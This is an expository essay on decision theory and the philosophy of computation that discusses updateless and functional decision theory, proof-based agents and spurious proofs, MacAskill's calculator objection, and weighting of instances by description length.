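*Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism* rejects Anderson and Piccinini's attempt to combine the earlier proposals into one account of what computation is. (Unlimited pancomputationalism is the view that every system runs every computation.) The paper treats causes, mechanisms and meanings as grounds for choosing one computational description over another, depending on what a scientist wants to know.

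Curtis-Trudel develops this idea with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for its number, we don't know whether to say 52 cards or one pack. This doesn't make counting trivial, because once we know that the question is about cards, only 52 is right. Curtis-Trudel thinks that a system likewise implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which is Copeland's term. Relative to the narrow reading, Shagrir's circuit is an AND gate, not an OR gate.

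The scheme then comes from the context. Engineers design modern chips to settle near 0 volts or near 2 or 3 volts, so it makes sense to group the voltages around those values. For brains, researchers look for a scheme that fits behaviour and what they know of neurons, and several schemes may fit the evidence. Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is an informative general rule for choosing between schemes, and accepts that scientists with different schemes may sometimes talk past each other.

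The account gives one answer in each context that fixes a scheme, but no answer without a context. This matters little for most science. It is a bigger problem for a theory of consciousness, because whether someone is in pain presumably doesn't depend on what a scientist is trying to explain.

Schweizer goes further and keeps the simple mapping account, on which the circuit runs AND, OR and everything else. He restricts only which mappings are worth using. Suppose cognitive scientists came to think that the brain processes sentences in an internal language. Their mapping would have to fit the brain's anatomy and real inputs such as spoken questions. If one symbolic state follows another in the theory, the corresponding brain states should occur in the same order, and experimenters could check whether they do. Schweizer replies "Yes, and so what?" to the objection that a bucket of water also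 has a mapping to the same language.

Many of his restrictions resemble the mechanistic ones, but he regards them as rules for good explanation, not as conditions a system must meet to compute. He compares computational states to point masses and frictionless surfaces, which physicists use without believing that they exist. He also sees no reason to expect only one mapping to fit all the evidence. This defence implies that there is no fact about which computation a brain *really* performs.

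An agent could itself be built from Shagrir's circuits. If 1 means "cooperate" and 0 means "defect", and the last gate outputs 3 volts, the agent has defected on the narrow reading and cooperated on the broad one. In a real game, something has to register the move. If the button marked "cooperate" responds only above 5 volts, the payoffs depend on the narrow reading, and the other player can ignore the broad one. Similarly, if a predictor runs a copy of the circuit and reads its output with a voltmeter, her forecast depends on which voltages she counts as 1. William MacAskill later raised a related objection to FDT, using a pair of calculators.

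The ambiguity is more serious for a copy whose output nobody reads. No button or voltmeter then gives a reason to prefer either interpretation, and the output doesn't affect what anyone receives. An agent can leave such a copy out of its calculations if it asks only what depends on its choice. But if it wants to know how many instances it has, or whether it might be one of them, only a context-free account of implementation could provide the answer.

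## Decision theories that choose for all instances at once

An agent that considers only what its choice affects still has to work out what that includes. From 2009, contributors to the web forum LessWrong and researchers close to it developed two methods for working this out. In one, the agent starts from a description of the world and deduces what follows from each output it might return. In the other, it starts from a diagram that already shows what depends on its decision function.

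### World programs

Yudkowsky had mentioned a "timeless decision theory", a forerunner of FDT, without publishing it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) doubted that he would publish it soon and assembled an alternative from ideas then under discussion on the forum, which became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT). Yudkowsky responded with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, in which he advises an agent to choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation.

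Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S knows its own source code and receives a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data. It has to return a string, and the question is what follows if it returns Y instead of Z.

If S returns Y instead of Z on input X, any program that calls S with X will receive Y, and S can trace the difference through the rest of that program's run. Dai calls these effects computational consequences. He adds logical consequences, which reach programs that never call S. If a program instead calls S′, which has different code but always gives the same output as S, S's choice also determines what S′ returns. The same is true if S′ returns only the first bit of S's output, or agrees with S on only some inputs. Dai's theory therefore covered partial matches from the start, including some that few people would call copies.

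To apply this to the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. On receiving X, the agent looks for every place where this *world program* calls S with input X, and returns the output that makes the program run the way the agent likes best. If the agent doesn't know which program the universe is, it considers many and weights them by probability. It also needs what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a routine that estimates how each program would run given each output.

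One of his examples is *counterfactual mugging*. The agent has $100, and a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The world program calls S only in the heads branch. In the tails branch it calls a prediction routine, and S has to analyze that routine to determine how closely the forecast follows its own output. If Omega is always right, paying leaves the agent with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The agent therefore pays, and it is called "updateless" because it still counts the tails branch after learning that the coin landed heads. Paying is better whenever Omega's forecasts are right more than 50.5% of the time.

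Dai soon revised the theory, because choosing an output for one input at a time can fail when instances receive different inputs. Suppose an agent and its copy learn that they are number 1 and number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. Neither has a reason to prefer A or B, and if both settle ties alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. In the revised theory, the agent chooses a whole mapping f from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives its expected utility as

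EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the possible histories E of the world programs. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the value of E. The mapping "A for number 1, B for number 2" and its reverse are each worth $10 to each player, while "always A" and "always B" are worth nothing. The players must still break the tie between the two good mappings, but any fixed rule works because both players apply it to the same list.

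Dai left open how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics and how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program. The second problem implicitly includes the question of where the agent's instances are. In a program that calls S by name, the call shows exactly where the agent's choice comes in, but nothing in a brain or a chip is labeled this way.

### Proofs in place of a list of instances

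In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) used a small formal model to show that an agent can sometimes do without the labels. He credits Vladimir Nesov's idea of "ambient control", which built on Dai's theory. The model has two programs: world(), which takes no input and returns the agent's utility as a number, and agent(), which returns an action. The agent can read the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u". It then takes the action with the largest u it has found.

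We can write the copy dilemma as a world program that runs the agent twice, once under another name:

```
def agent():
    search for proofs that "agent() = a implies world() = u"
    return the a with the largest u found

def clone():
    the same search, with every variable renamed

def world():
    return payoff(agent(), clone())
```

Here payoff() looks up the agent's payoff in the table from the beginning of the report. The name "agent" appears only once in world(). If the agent merely replaced that one call with each possible action, it would treat the clone's move as an unknown, and defecting would look better whatever the clone did. A proof search finds more:

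1. Suppose agent() returns "cooperate".
2. The code of clone() goes through the same steps as the code of agent(), so both return the same action. Then clone() returns "cooperate" too.
3. The payoff for mutual cooperation is 3, so world() returns 3.

The same reasoning from "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates. It only had to prove that two programs return the same value, without being told that clone() was an instance or deciding whether to call it one. When a reader asked what the proof search added to replacing the calls to agent(), Slepnev replied "Admittedly, not much", except that the agent will notice another function that provably gives the same output. For an agent that doesn't know where its instances are, noticing such functions is the most useful part of the method.

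However, the agent must be able to find the proof. Step 2 is easy when the clone differs only in its variable names. If the clone has been rewritten from scratch, the shortest proof may exceed the agent's limit, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always agree. If the agent can't prove anything about the clone's move, it may not be able to prove anything about its own payoff either.

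The world program doesn't have to mention the agent. A comment under Slepnev's post describes a world program as a fixed calculation without parameters, whose dependence on the agent has to be inferred by logic. In principle, the program could describe only particles and fields. The agent would then need to prove statements such as "if agent() returns 'cooperate', this wire carries 5 volts". Such a proof would have to show that the chip's physics reproduces the steps of agent(), so the interpretation mapping would be part of the proof instead of one of the agent's assumptions. The proof would also be far too long for any real agent to find.

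The answer also depends on how much history the world program includes. If the program covers the filming of an earlier run of the agent, the agent can prove that the film's ending matches its output. If the program starts after the filming and lists the film's ending as a fixed fact, the agent finds no dependence between the ending and its output.

### The choice between five and ten dollars

A deterministic agent returns only one action, so any supposition that it takes a different one is false. In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If an agent never takes a $10 bill, then "if the agent takes the bill, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes the bill, it gets a million dollars" are both true. A *spurious proof* establishes a statement like these, which is true only because the agent won't take the action in the "if" clause.

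A spurious proof can cause the behaviour that makes it correct. Suppose an agent may take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields x dollars and taking the $10 yields y dollars, for some x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10. This seemingly sensible rule can go wrong because of the following statement, B: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

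1. Suppose B has a proof that the agent can find. Then the agent takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of B is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Hence, if B has such a proof, B is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this from its source code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if B is provable, then B is true", it can also prove B.

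So if the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof of B and takes the $5. Its reasoning is valid and everything it has proved is true, but it has no interpretation of "if I took the $10" under which the statement would be false.

Slepnev's agent avoids this trap because it collects all the proofs within its limit and acts on the largest payoff. It can easily prove that taking the $10 yields $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, it could combine the two to prove that it won't take the $10. It could then prove that taking the $10 yields a million dollars, which would lead it to take the $10 and make its earlier conclusion false. If the axioms are sound and the limit leaves room for these extra steps, the spurious proof can't exist. But this protection relies on a short proof of the real payoff. In a complicated world, the agent might find a spurious proof and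 miss the real one.

At best, the method works only for the agent's own choices. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, study a similar algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each, looks for an action it can prove leads to that outcome, returning the first it finds. They apply it to another program, which always chooses Low. The actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. Since the program never chooses Med, the algorithm can prove that choosing Med would yield 3, and if it checks Med before High, it wrongly reports Med as the best action.

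An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs lacks even the protection that Slepnev's agent has. Another comment on his post describes a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent is 99% confident that action 1 yields 1 and that action 2 yields 5, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Read as plain "if" statements, both beliefs are true, the first because the agent never takes action 1. An agent can therefore assign high probability only to truths and still choose badly, and checking its beliefs against what happens cannot correct it.

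### A node for the decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares ran into the same obstacle in 2017. They wanted a way to suppose that any given statement of logic or mathematics is true and adjust the agent's other beliefs to fit. They didn't know how to define such an operation, so they used the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl instead.

In such a graph, each node stands for a variable and each arrow for an influence. To ask what would happen if an agent acted differently, we *intervene* on the node for its act. We set the node to the value we want, ignore the arrows that lead into it, and let the change spread along the arrows that lead out. Pearl writes this as do(Act = a). A CDT agent evaluates its options in this way. An FDT agent's graph has an additional node, F, for the output of its decision function, and the agent intervenes there. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*,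 Ben Levinstein and Soares give the resulting expected utility, which in simplified notation is

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(F = a)) × u(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states s of the world. P(s | do(F = a)) is the probability of s after the agent has set F to a, and u(a, s) is the value of performing a in s. The formula for CDT is the same, with Act in place of F.

Yudkowsky and Soares write the function F as FDT(P, G), because its output depends on the agent's probabilities P and graph G. The graph therefore contains a node whose name refers to the graph itself. They explain that this is harmless because programs can contain accurate descriptions of themselves, and the agent doesn't need to know the node's value to suppose different values for it.

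For the copy dilemma, we can put F at the top of the graph, with one arrow to the agent's move and another to the copy's move. An arrow leads from each move to the agent's payoff. No arrow connects the two moves, because the players can't communicate.

If the agent sets F to "cooperate", the change spreads down both arrows and the copy certainly cooperates, so the expected utility is 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3. If it sets F to "defect", the copy certainly defects, and the expected utility is 0 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 1. The agent therefore cooperates. A CDT agent with the same graph would intervene on its own move instead of on F. The change would never reach F or the copy, so defecting would look better.

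The graph can also represent an unreliable copy. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. We add a node for this random element, with an arrow to the opponent's move. With the payoffs used here, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. An FDT agent cooperates as long as the opponent matches it with probability above 5/7.

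### Which processes hang from the node

These calculations are easy because someone has already drawn the arrow from F to the copy's move. Without that arrow, the formula recommends defection. FDT therefore requires the agent to know, before it calculates, which physical processes depend on its function node.

Statistics alone can't supply this knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion can share one table of probabilities, with "two-boxing" renamed "smoking" and "empty box" renamed "death". FDT still recommends different choices in the two cases, only because there is an arrow from F to the predictor's forecast but none from F to the cancer.

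Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. No one had done the same for the arrows that lead from F, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They aren't sure that Pearl's framework is suited to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work on FDT, also published *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. In it, Soares likewise says that researchers can handle these dependencies in many simple cases but have no general method.

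Soares and Fallenstein had already explained why the graph is hard to draw. An accurate description of the world contains transistors or neurons, so the agent has to simplify that description until its own algorithm is a single node. It then has to recognize the same algorithm elsewhere, even if it's written in a different programming language or someone has deliberately disguised it. The agent also needs arrows to opponents who match it only 80% of the time and to people who reason from a rough model of it.

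The agent's own body can also be hard to locate. A decision function has a separate output for each input, so the graph needs a separate node for each. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills box B if she forecasts that the agent will take only box B on seeing it full. Her forecast depends on F(full), the output for an agent that sees a full box. The agent's action depends on F(full) if the box is full and on F(empty) if it is empty. So an agent that sees a full box and considers taking both has to imagine that the box is probably empty and that F(empty) determines its action. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. Setting F(full) to one box then yields $990,010 on average, and setting it to both yields $11,000, so the agent takes only box B. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account of this reasoning,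 the agent says only that its body "maybe" implements the procedure it is now running.

We might try to avoid the question of which processes are instances by reversing the order of work. Instead of finding the instances and then making them change together, the agent can suppose each output in turn and see which processes change. In the terms of Slepnev's model, it compares what it can prove under each supposition:

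| Process in the world program | If agent() returns "cooperate" | If agent() returns "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| The clone's move | Cooperate | Defect |
| A scribe's note of the agent's move | "Cooperate" | "Defect" |
| The move of a player built to do the opposite | Defect | Cooperate |
| A table entry filled in by dice | "Cooperate" | "Cooperate" |
| The temperature of a rock at 9 a.m. | T | T |

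This test excludes the rock without needing a theory of implementation. When the agent supposes that it defects, the rock's temperature stays the same, and so does its label under a mapping like Putnam's. Someone could write a mapping that calls agent() and labels the rock to match the output. The labels would then change with the agent's choice, but the temperature still wouldn't, so an agent whose payoff depends on physical facts could ignore the labels. The lock-step rule seemed to require the agent to suppose that its choice affects the rock's temperature, but this test does not.

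The test picks out everything that depends on the agent, including things that are not its instances. The scribe and the contrary player both pass, though neither runs the agent's function in the ordinary sense. This is not a problem when the agent is choosing a move, because it needs to take both into account. But an agent that wants to count its copies would need a further test to separate the clone from the scribe.

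With a graph like the one for FDT, the test is circular, because the processes that change when the agent intervenes on F are the ones somebody drew arrows to. A proof-based agent derives its answers from the world program, so the agent can learn something new from the test. But if its axioms prove that it won't defect, they also prove that if it defects, the rock melts, so every process seems to depend on its choice.

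The graph is more useful when the agent already knows roughly what depends on it. It handles chance and unreliable predictors easily, and no spurious proof can interfere because each dependence is represented explicitly. The proof search can find an instance that nobody listed, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that it fails when the outcome is random, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what the agent will do. It also needs a complete world program, and Dai left open how an agent could obtain one that matches the physical universe.

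## The objection that instances are indeterminate

An FDT agent needs to know which processes depend on its decision function. It can work this out from a graph or a proof search only if someone has first described the world correctly. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that there may be no fact about which processes these are, and so no correct description to give. In June 2026, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument in an essay that calls FDT "not even wrong, also wrong".

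### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country. The foreign calculator is identical except that it displays a minus sign wherever ours would not, and omits it wherever ours would display one.

| Keys pressed | Ordinary display | Foreign display | Foreign answer if "−" means negative | Foreign answer if "−" means positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
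| 6288 + 1048 | 7336 | −7336 | Minus 7336 | Plus 7336 |
| 3 − 8 | −5 | 5 | Plus 5 | Minus 5 |

If the minus sign means the same in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then negates it, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If people there write "−7336" for the number we write as "7336", it runs our algorithm in another notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, with no deeper fact about whether they run the same algorithm.

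His argument against FDT has five steps:

1. What an FDT agent should do in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor runs or represents the agent's algorithm, or relies on something that merely correlates with the agent's choice.
2. Which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs.
3. Nothing makes one interpretation the correct one.
4. So there is no fact about whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm.
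5. So there is no fact about what the agent should do. It should take one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

The calculator example doesn't support step 3 well enough. Its two readings exchange labels but group the physical states in the same way, unlike the readings of Shagrir's voltage circuit, which group them differently. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay suggested that we could use Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata, at least in principle, to determine whether two systems implement the same algorithm, and that the calculators do, with different labels. This seems right about the calculators, but it wouldn't help with the voltage circuit, so MacAskill could repair his argument by switching to that example.

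Step 1 is a bigger problem. A forecast can depend on an agent's function even if the predictor only watches a film of an earlier run. MacAskill anticipates such a reply, and believes the same indeterminacy would affect any account of similar algorithms, or of dependence between different algorithms. But he doesn't argue for this separately, and the calculator example gives some reason to doubt it.

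### What one display tells us about the other

Another reader of the 2026 essay pointed out that each calculator's output helps us work out the other's. If we suppose the ordinary calculator shows 7336, we can infer that the foreign one shows −7336, whatever the minus sign means to its users. The reader admitted that this is a useful test only for programs that are hard to run, since anyone can add 6288 and 1048 directly. But an agent in the middle of a decision doesn't yet know its own output, so such an inference helps it.

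Suppose the predictor's simulation in Newcomb's problem is perfect except that its display is reversed too. It prints "both boxes" when the agent would take one, and "one box" when the agent would take both. The contents of box B depend on what the predictor does with the printout. If she corrects for the reversal, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If she takes the printout at face value, she fills the box for agents who would take both, so one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. FDT's recommendation is definite in both cases, whether or not we say the simulation runs the agent's algorithm. In a related reply in 2019, Stuart Armstrong argued that the two calculators are isomorphic and that the problem itself shows which interpretation matters.

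Some defenders of FDT say that the foreign calculator runs the ordinary addition function and then adds the sign. Critics answer that we could as easily say the ordinary calculator runs the foreign function and then removes the sign. An FDT agent doesn't have to settle this, because it only needs to know that both displays follow from the same sum.

Being informative about a choice isn't enough, because eye colour may be informative too. The reader who proposed the test meant something stricter than a statistical link. He imagined two players, one in a red room and one in a blue room, whose programs are written in languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. An agent can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, and that swapping "red" and "blue" throughout its reasoning leaves every step valid. If it supposes that it cooperates,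 it can then deduce that the other player does too, but it can't deduce anything about people's eyes in this way.

### If everything runs the agent's function

MacAskill says that FDT's defenders could best respond with a convincing theory of when two physical processes run the same algorithm. But he expects most such theories to allow many processes to run many algorithms at once. He imagines that the process underlying some part of the American economy happens to be isomorphic to FDT's algorithm, so that its states correspond to the algorithm's and follow one another in the same pattern. Then, if the algorithm had returned a different output, both the predictor and the economy would have acted differently. The difference to the economy could outweigh anything in the boxes, though it is clearly irrelevant to the choice.

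Putnam's theorem makes the argument much stronger, because it replaces one unlikely coincidence with almost everything:

1. On the simple mapping account, almost every physical process implements the agent's decision function.
2. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, all implementations of a function vary together in the situations that an FDT agent imagines.
3. Yudkowsky and Soares require the agent to imagine changes in "all and only those things" that depend on the output of its decision procedure.
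4. So the agent must imagine almost everything changing with its choice.

This would change the copy dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives the agent 3 and mutual defection gives it 1. Suppose a bank with no connection to either player will pay the agent 10 if a certain rock is above 20°C at noon. Someone offers a mapping under which the rock's warming is the agent's deliberation and "above 20°C" stands for "defect". If the agent accepts the rock as an instance and applies the lock-step rule, cooperating is worth 3 + 0 = 3 and defecting is worth 1 + 10 = 11. Let r be the probability that the rock is above 20°C at noon if it is not an instance.

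| How the agent treats the rock | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to its choice | 3 + 10r | 1 + 10r | Cooperate |
| An instance, with "warm" standing for "defect" | 3 | 11 | Defect |
| An instance, with "warm" standing for "cooperate" | 13 | 1 | Cooperate |

Any unrelated payment above 2 reverses the recommendation. The last two rows also show that the agent can't accept every mapping. If it did, supposing that it defects would require the rock to be both above 20°C and not above 20°C.

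### From implementing to depending

The argument infers a claim about temperatures from a claim about labels. Suppose the agent in fact cooperates and the rock reaches 24°C. The mapping that fits assigns "cooperate" to 24°C. If the function had returned "defect", that mapping would no longer fit, but one that assigns "defect" to 24°C would. The rock would still count as an implementation and its output would still agree with the agent's, so the lock-step rule would hold. But the bank pays for heat, and nothing in this supposition gives the agent a reason to change the rock's temperature.

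Under a mapping like Putnam's, the rule therefore applies only to what we call the rock's state. To get 11 for defection, the agent would have to keep the mapping fixed and change the rock, even though whoever wrote the mapping chose it to fit what the rock did. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of a similar mistake. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, but neither colour depends on the other. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink.

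The published abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes implementations of one function as having identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". That is plausible if implementing a function means having a structure from which the function's output follows, but not if it means only that someone can find a matching mapping afterwards. FDT's defenders can therefore reject the reductio even if they accept the simple mapping account, provided they stop inferring dependence from implementation.

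### Accidental matches that support counterfactuals

The economy is harder to dismiss than the rock if it meets Chalmers's conditions. Suppose that, by accident, separate markets correspond to the separate parts of the agent's algorithm, and each market would respond correctly to any combination of states in the others. The mapping would then hold whatever inputs the economy received.

This still doesn't prove dependence, because Chalmers's conditionals vary the input and keep the function the same, while FDT's suppositions keep the input the same and vary what the function returns. The predictor's dice table, for example, gives the right answer to every input but would stay the same if the function returned something else.

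But the economy has more in common with the agent than the dice table does. We can hold fixed how each market responds to the others, just as we hold fixed how each transistor in the copy's computer responds to its neighbours. If those responses reproduce the agent's reasoning step by step, and we suppose that this reasoning ends in "defect", we can infer how the economy ends up for the same reason that we can infer what the copy does. With the dice table, the final answer is one of the facts we hold fixed.

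FDT's defenders also can't exclude the economy on the grounds that nobody designed it to match the agent's deliberation. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently, and say that the relationship between them need not be causal. If the agent really knew that part of the economy was running its own deliberation on the same input, and that it would receive 10 when that deliberation ended in "defect", then 11 against 3 would be the right comparison under FDT. This result is strange, but the reasoning behind it is much like the reasoning for cooperating with a distant copy. Critics who already reject that reasoning can count the economy as further evidence against FDT.

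How often we should expect such accidents depends on the algorithm. A combinatorial-state automaton with ten two-valued parts and no inputs has 10,240 conditionals about single parts. If each had an even chance of holding by luck, the chance that a given mapping satisfied all of them would be about one in 10³⁰⁸². A ring of ten lamps, where each lamp only copies its neighbour, needs just twenty conditionals, so the chance would be about one in a million. Accidental instances of very simple functions may therefore be common, while an accidental instance of a complicated agent would be very surprising. But these odds are for a single mapping. A system as large as an economy allows an enormous number of mappings, so we can't work out from them alone how likely it is that *some* mapping works.

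### What dependence would have to be

If implementing a function doesn't guarantee dependence on it, an FDT agent needs a separate account of dependence. Schwarz had already complained in 2018 that there wasn't one. His *On Functional Decision Theory* is an edited version of the report he wrote on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as a referee for a philosophy journal.

Schwarz's main worry is that FDT requires an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but they then accept whatever follows from the falsehood, and every statement does. By that standard, Schwarz says, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill reaches a similar result by considering the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He thinks its laws of nature would be so different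 that it might contain no atoms, and hence nothing of value.

Schwarz also asks how much of the function should change when the agent supposes a new output for a problem P. If the agent can't hold the output for another problem, P′, fixed, it may choose an act in P because of the benefits of a different act in P′. This matters for accidental instances too. If the economy is running the agent's function on some other input, this gives the agent no reason to defect in the copy dilemma unless the two outputs change together.

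Schwarz suggests a less paradoxical supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem," which could be true because some possible agents do choose A. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant of FDT in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They argued that this doesn't help, because the agent must still imagine that its predictors forecast as though its actual function had behaved differently. But Schwarz's proposal does seem to help in some cases. If an agent had been a one-boxer, a predictor who studied it would have seen a one-boxer, through ordinary causes. The proposal helps less with the copy on the far side of the universe, because a copy that arose independently would presumably have stayed the same even if this agent had been a different kind of agent.

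Bentham's Bulldog considers whether an agent could use correlation instead. The agent would compare how much it would expect to receive if it learned that its algorithm outputs A with how much it would expect if it learned that the output is B. But this rule makes the same mistakes as EDT, at least by FDT's standards. It recommends taking one box even if the predictor looks only at a gene that correlates with two-boxing, and it recommends against smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

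A defender might restrict the rule to correlations with *other algorithms*, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a case in which an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The correlation now runs through an algorithm, but smoking still does no harm. The triviality arguments make the restriction look even worse, because if every lump of tissue runs some algorithm, the restriction doesn't exclude even the original lesion.

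Bentham's Bulldog also presents a puzzle about duplicates in his essay. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to it until that moment, and who then defects. It seems the agent should defect too, since cooperating against a defector yields 0 instead of 1. But if it defects, the two have behaved identically throughout and seem to run the same algorithm, so it should cooperate. If it cooperates, they turn out to run different algorithms, so it should defect. He adds that the agent isn't basing its decision on the duplicate's move, and that he is asking which act it has most *objective* reason to perform.

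The puzzle assumes that what the two players do on one occasion determines whether they run the same algorithm, which is the same weakness the simple mapping account has. If exact duplicates can diverge, chance must play some part in their decisions, and they may have been running the same partly random algorithm all along. The agent can then treat its duplicate like the unreliable copy that matches it only some of the time. The question about objective reason remains, but it has no neutral answer. If the agent holds its duplicate's defection fixed, it compares 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. If it treats both moves as changing together, it compares 3 with 1. Defenders of CDT and FDT disagree about which comparison it should make.

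Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT gives no recommendation in any case. This goes too far, because an agent that can read a program and prove it returns the same output as its own has a definite reason to cooperate with it. His objection is stronger for brothers, near-copies and predictors who use a rough model. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a reply from July 2026, presents FDT's advice as whatever an agent would have been wise to commit to beforehand. Its author concedes in a note that the agent still needs the correct counterfactuals for others who are similar but not identical to it.

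MacAskill raised a further objection based on these borderline cases. Suppose we start with a lesion that affects whether there is money in the box, and gradually make it more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends this family of theories, replied that any theory based on expected value has such switches, because a small change can make one option's value exceed another's. For example, if an agent gives probability p to the money depending on its function, and thinks the contents are otherwise fixed, one-boxing is better whenever 1,000,000p is more than 1,000, which means whenever p is above 0.1%. This is a good answer if the agent is merely uncertain whether the money depends on its function. But if there is no fact about whether it does, as MacAskill thinks, it is unclear what p is the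 probability of.

### Whether other theories need the same fact

Demski accepts much of the objection. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, he calls the lack of an account of logical suppositions a big challenge for FDT. He also agrees that a satisfactory theory of computation should not imply that nearly every process runs many algorithms at once, and considers this one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory. But he says he still needs there to be a fact about which algorithms physical processes run, for two reasons unrelated to choosing boxes.

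Anthropic reasoning concerns what an observer should believe about its own place in the world. An agent that might be any of several identical observers has to know which processes count as observers like itself before it can assign probabilities. A similar question arises in the theory of mind. Demski thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are taking place in it, whatever it is made of. He says that anyone who denies that there are facts about which computations are taking place can't hold a computational theory of mind, and he wonders what such a person would say about consciousness.

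This is a fair challenge to a critic who believes in computational minds, but it doesn't show that the fact exists. Searle would accept Demski's conditional and reject computationalism. A defender of CDT can be undecided about consciousness and still know what to do in Newcomb's problem. Demski at first argued that CDT faces the same difficulty, reasoning that physics is mathematics, so physical suppositions are ultimately mathematical. Another commenter answered that we can describe a physical system mathematically and ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. Demski agreed and said that he no longer endorsed the argument.

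To make a choice, an FDT agent needs a fact about what depends on its function. This differs slightly from the fact Demski needs about minds and observers, since a film can depend on the agent's function without being another observer like it. MacAskill's objection is therefore most serious for an agent that cares how many instances it has, or which of them it might be. For an agent choosing a move, Schwarz's question about what it means to suppose a different output at all is more pressing. Demski suggests treating such suppositions as subjective, much as Bayesians treat probabilities, though he grants that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

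## Weighting instances by the complexity of the interpretation

Suppose a bank pays 10 if a rock is warm. If an agent counts the warming rock as one of its instances, defecting against an exact copy looks better than cooperating, by 11 to 3. One reply is that a system can implement a function without depending on it. Another is that the rock should hardly count, because whoever wrote the mapping from the rock's states to the agent's put the agent's whole deliberation into that mapping. Several writers have tried to make the second reply exact by measuring how much information a mapping contains and giving an instance less weight the longer its mapping is.

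### Bits and weights

The *description length* of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million 1s has a short description because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Mappings have description lengths too, since we can write a mapping as a program that takes a physical state and returns a computational state.

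A mapping whose program is k bits long gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ, the chance that k tosses of a fair coin would spell out that program. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a 100-bit program gives about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1, as probabilities must.

Suppose the even-odd machine reads a thousand letters chosen at random. The light switch's mapping is as short after a thousand letters as after one. The rock gets warmer whatever the letters are, so its mapping has to include the sequence of Evens and Odds, which takes about a thousand bits. The rock's weight is therefore smaller than the switch's by a factor of roughly 10³⁰¹. But the rock still has a large weight as an instance of a machine that alternates between two states, because "even temperatures are A, odd ones are B" is a short mapping.

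### The chess-playing waterfall

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a related argument in 2011 that uses the difficulty of a mapping instead of its length. Suppose Niagara Falls can start in any of n states, each of which leads to a different final state. If we number the initial states from 1 to n, we can number the final states so that the falls carry out any rearrangement of those numbers. One of these rearrangements could encode a chess program.

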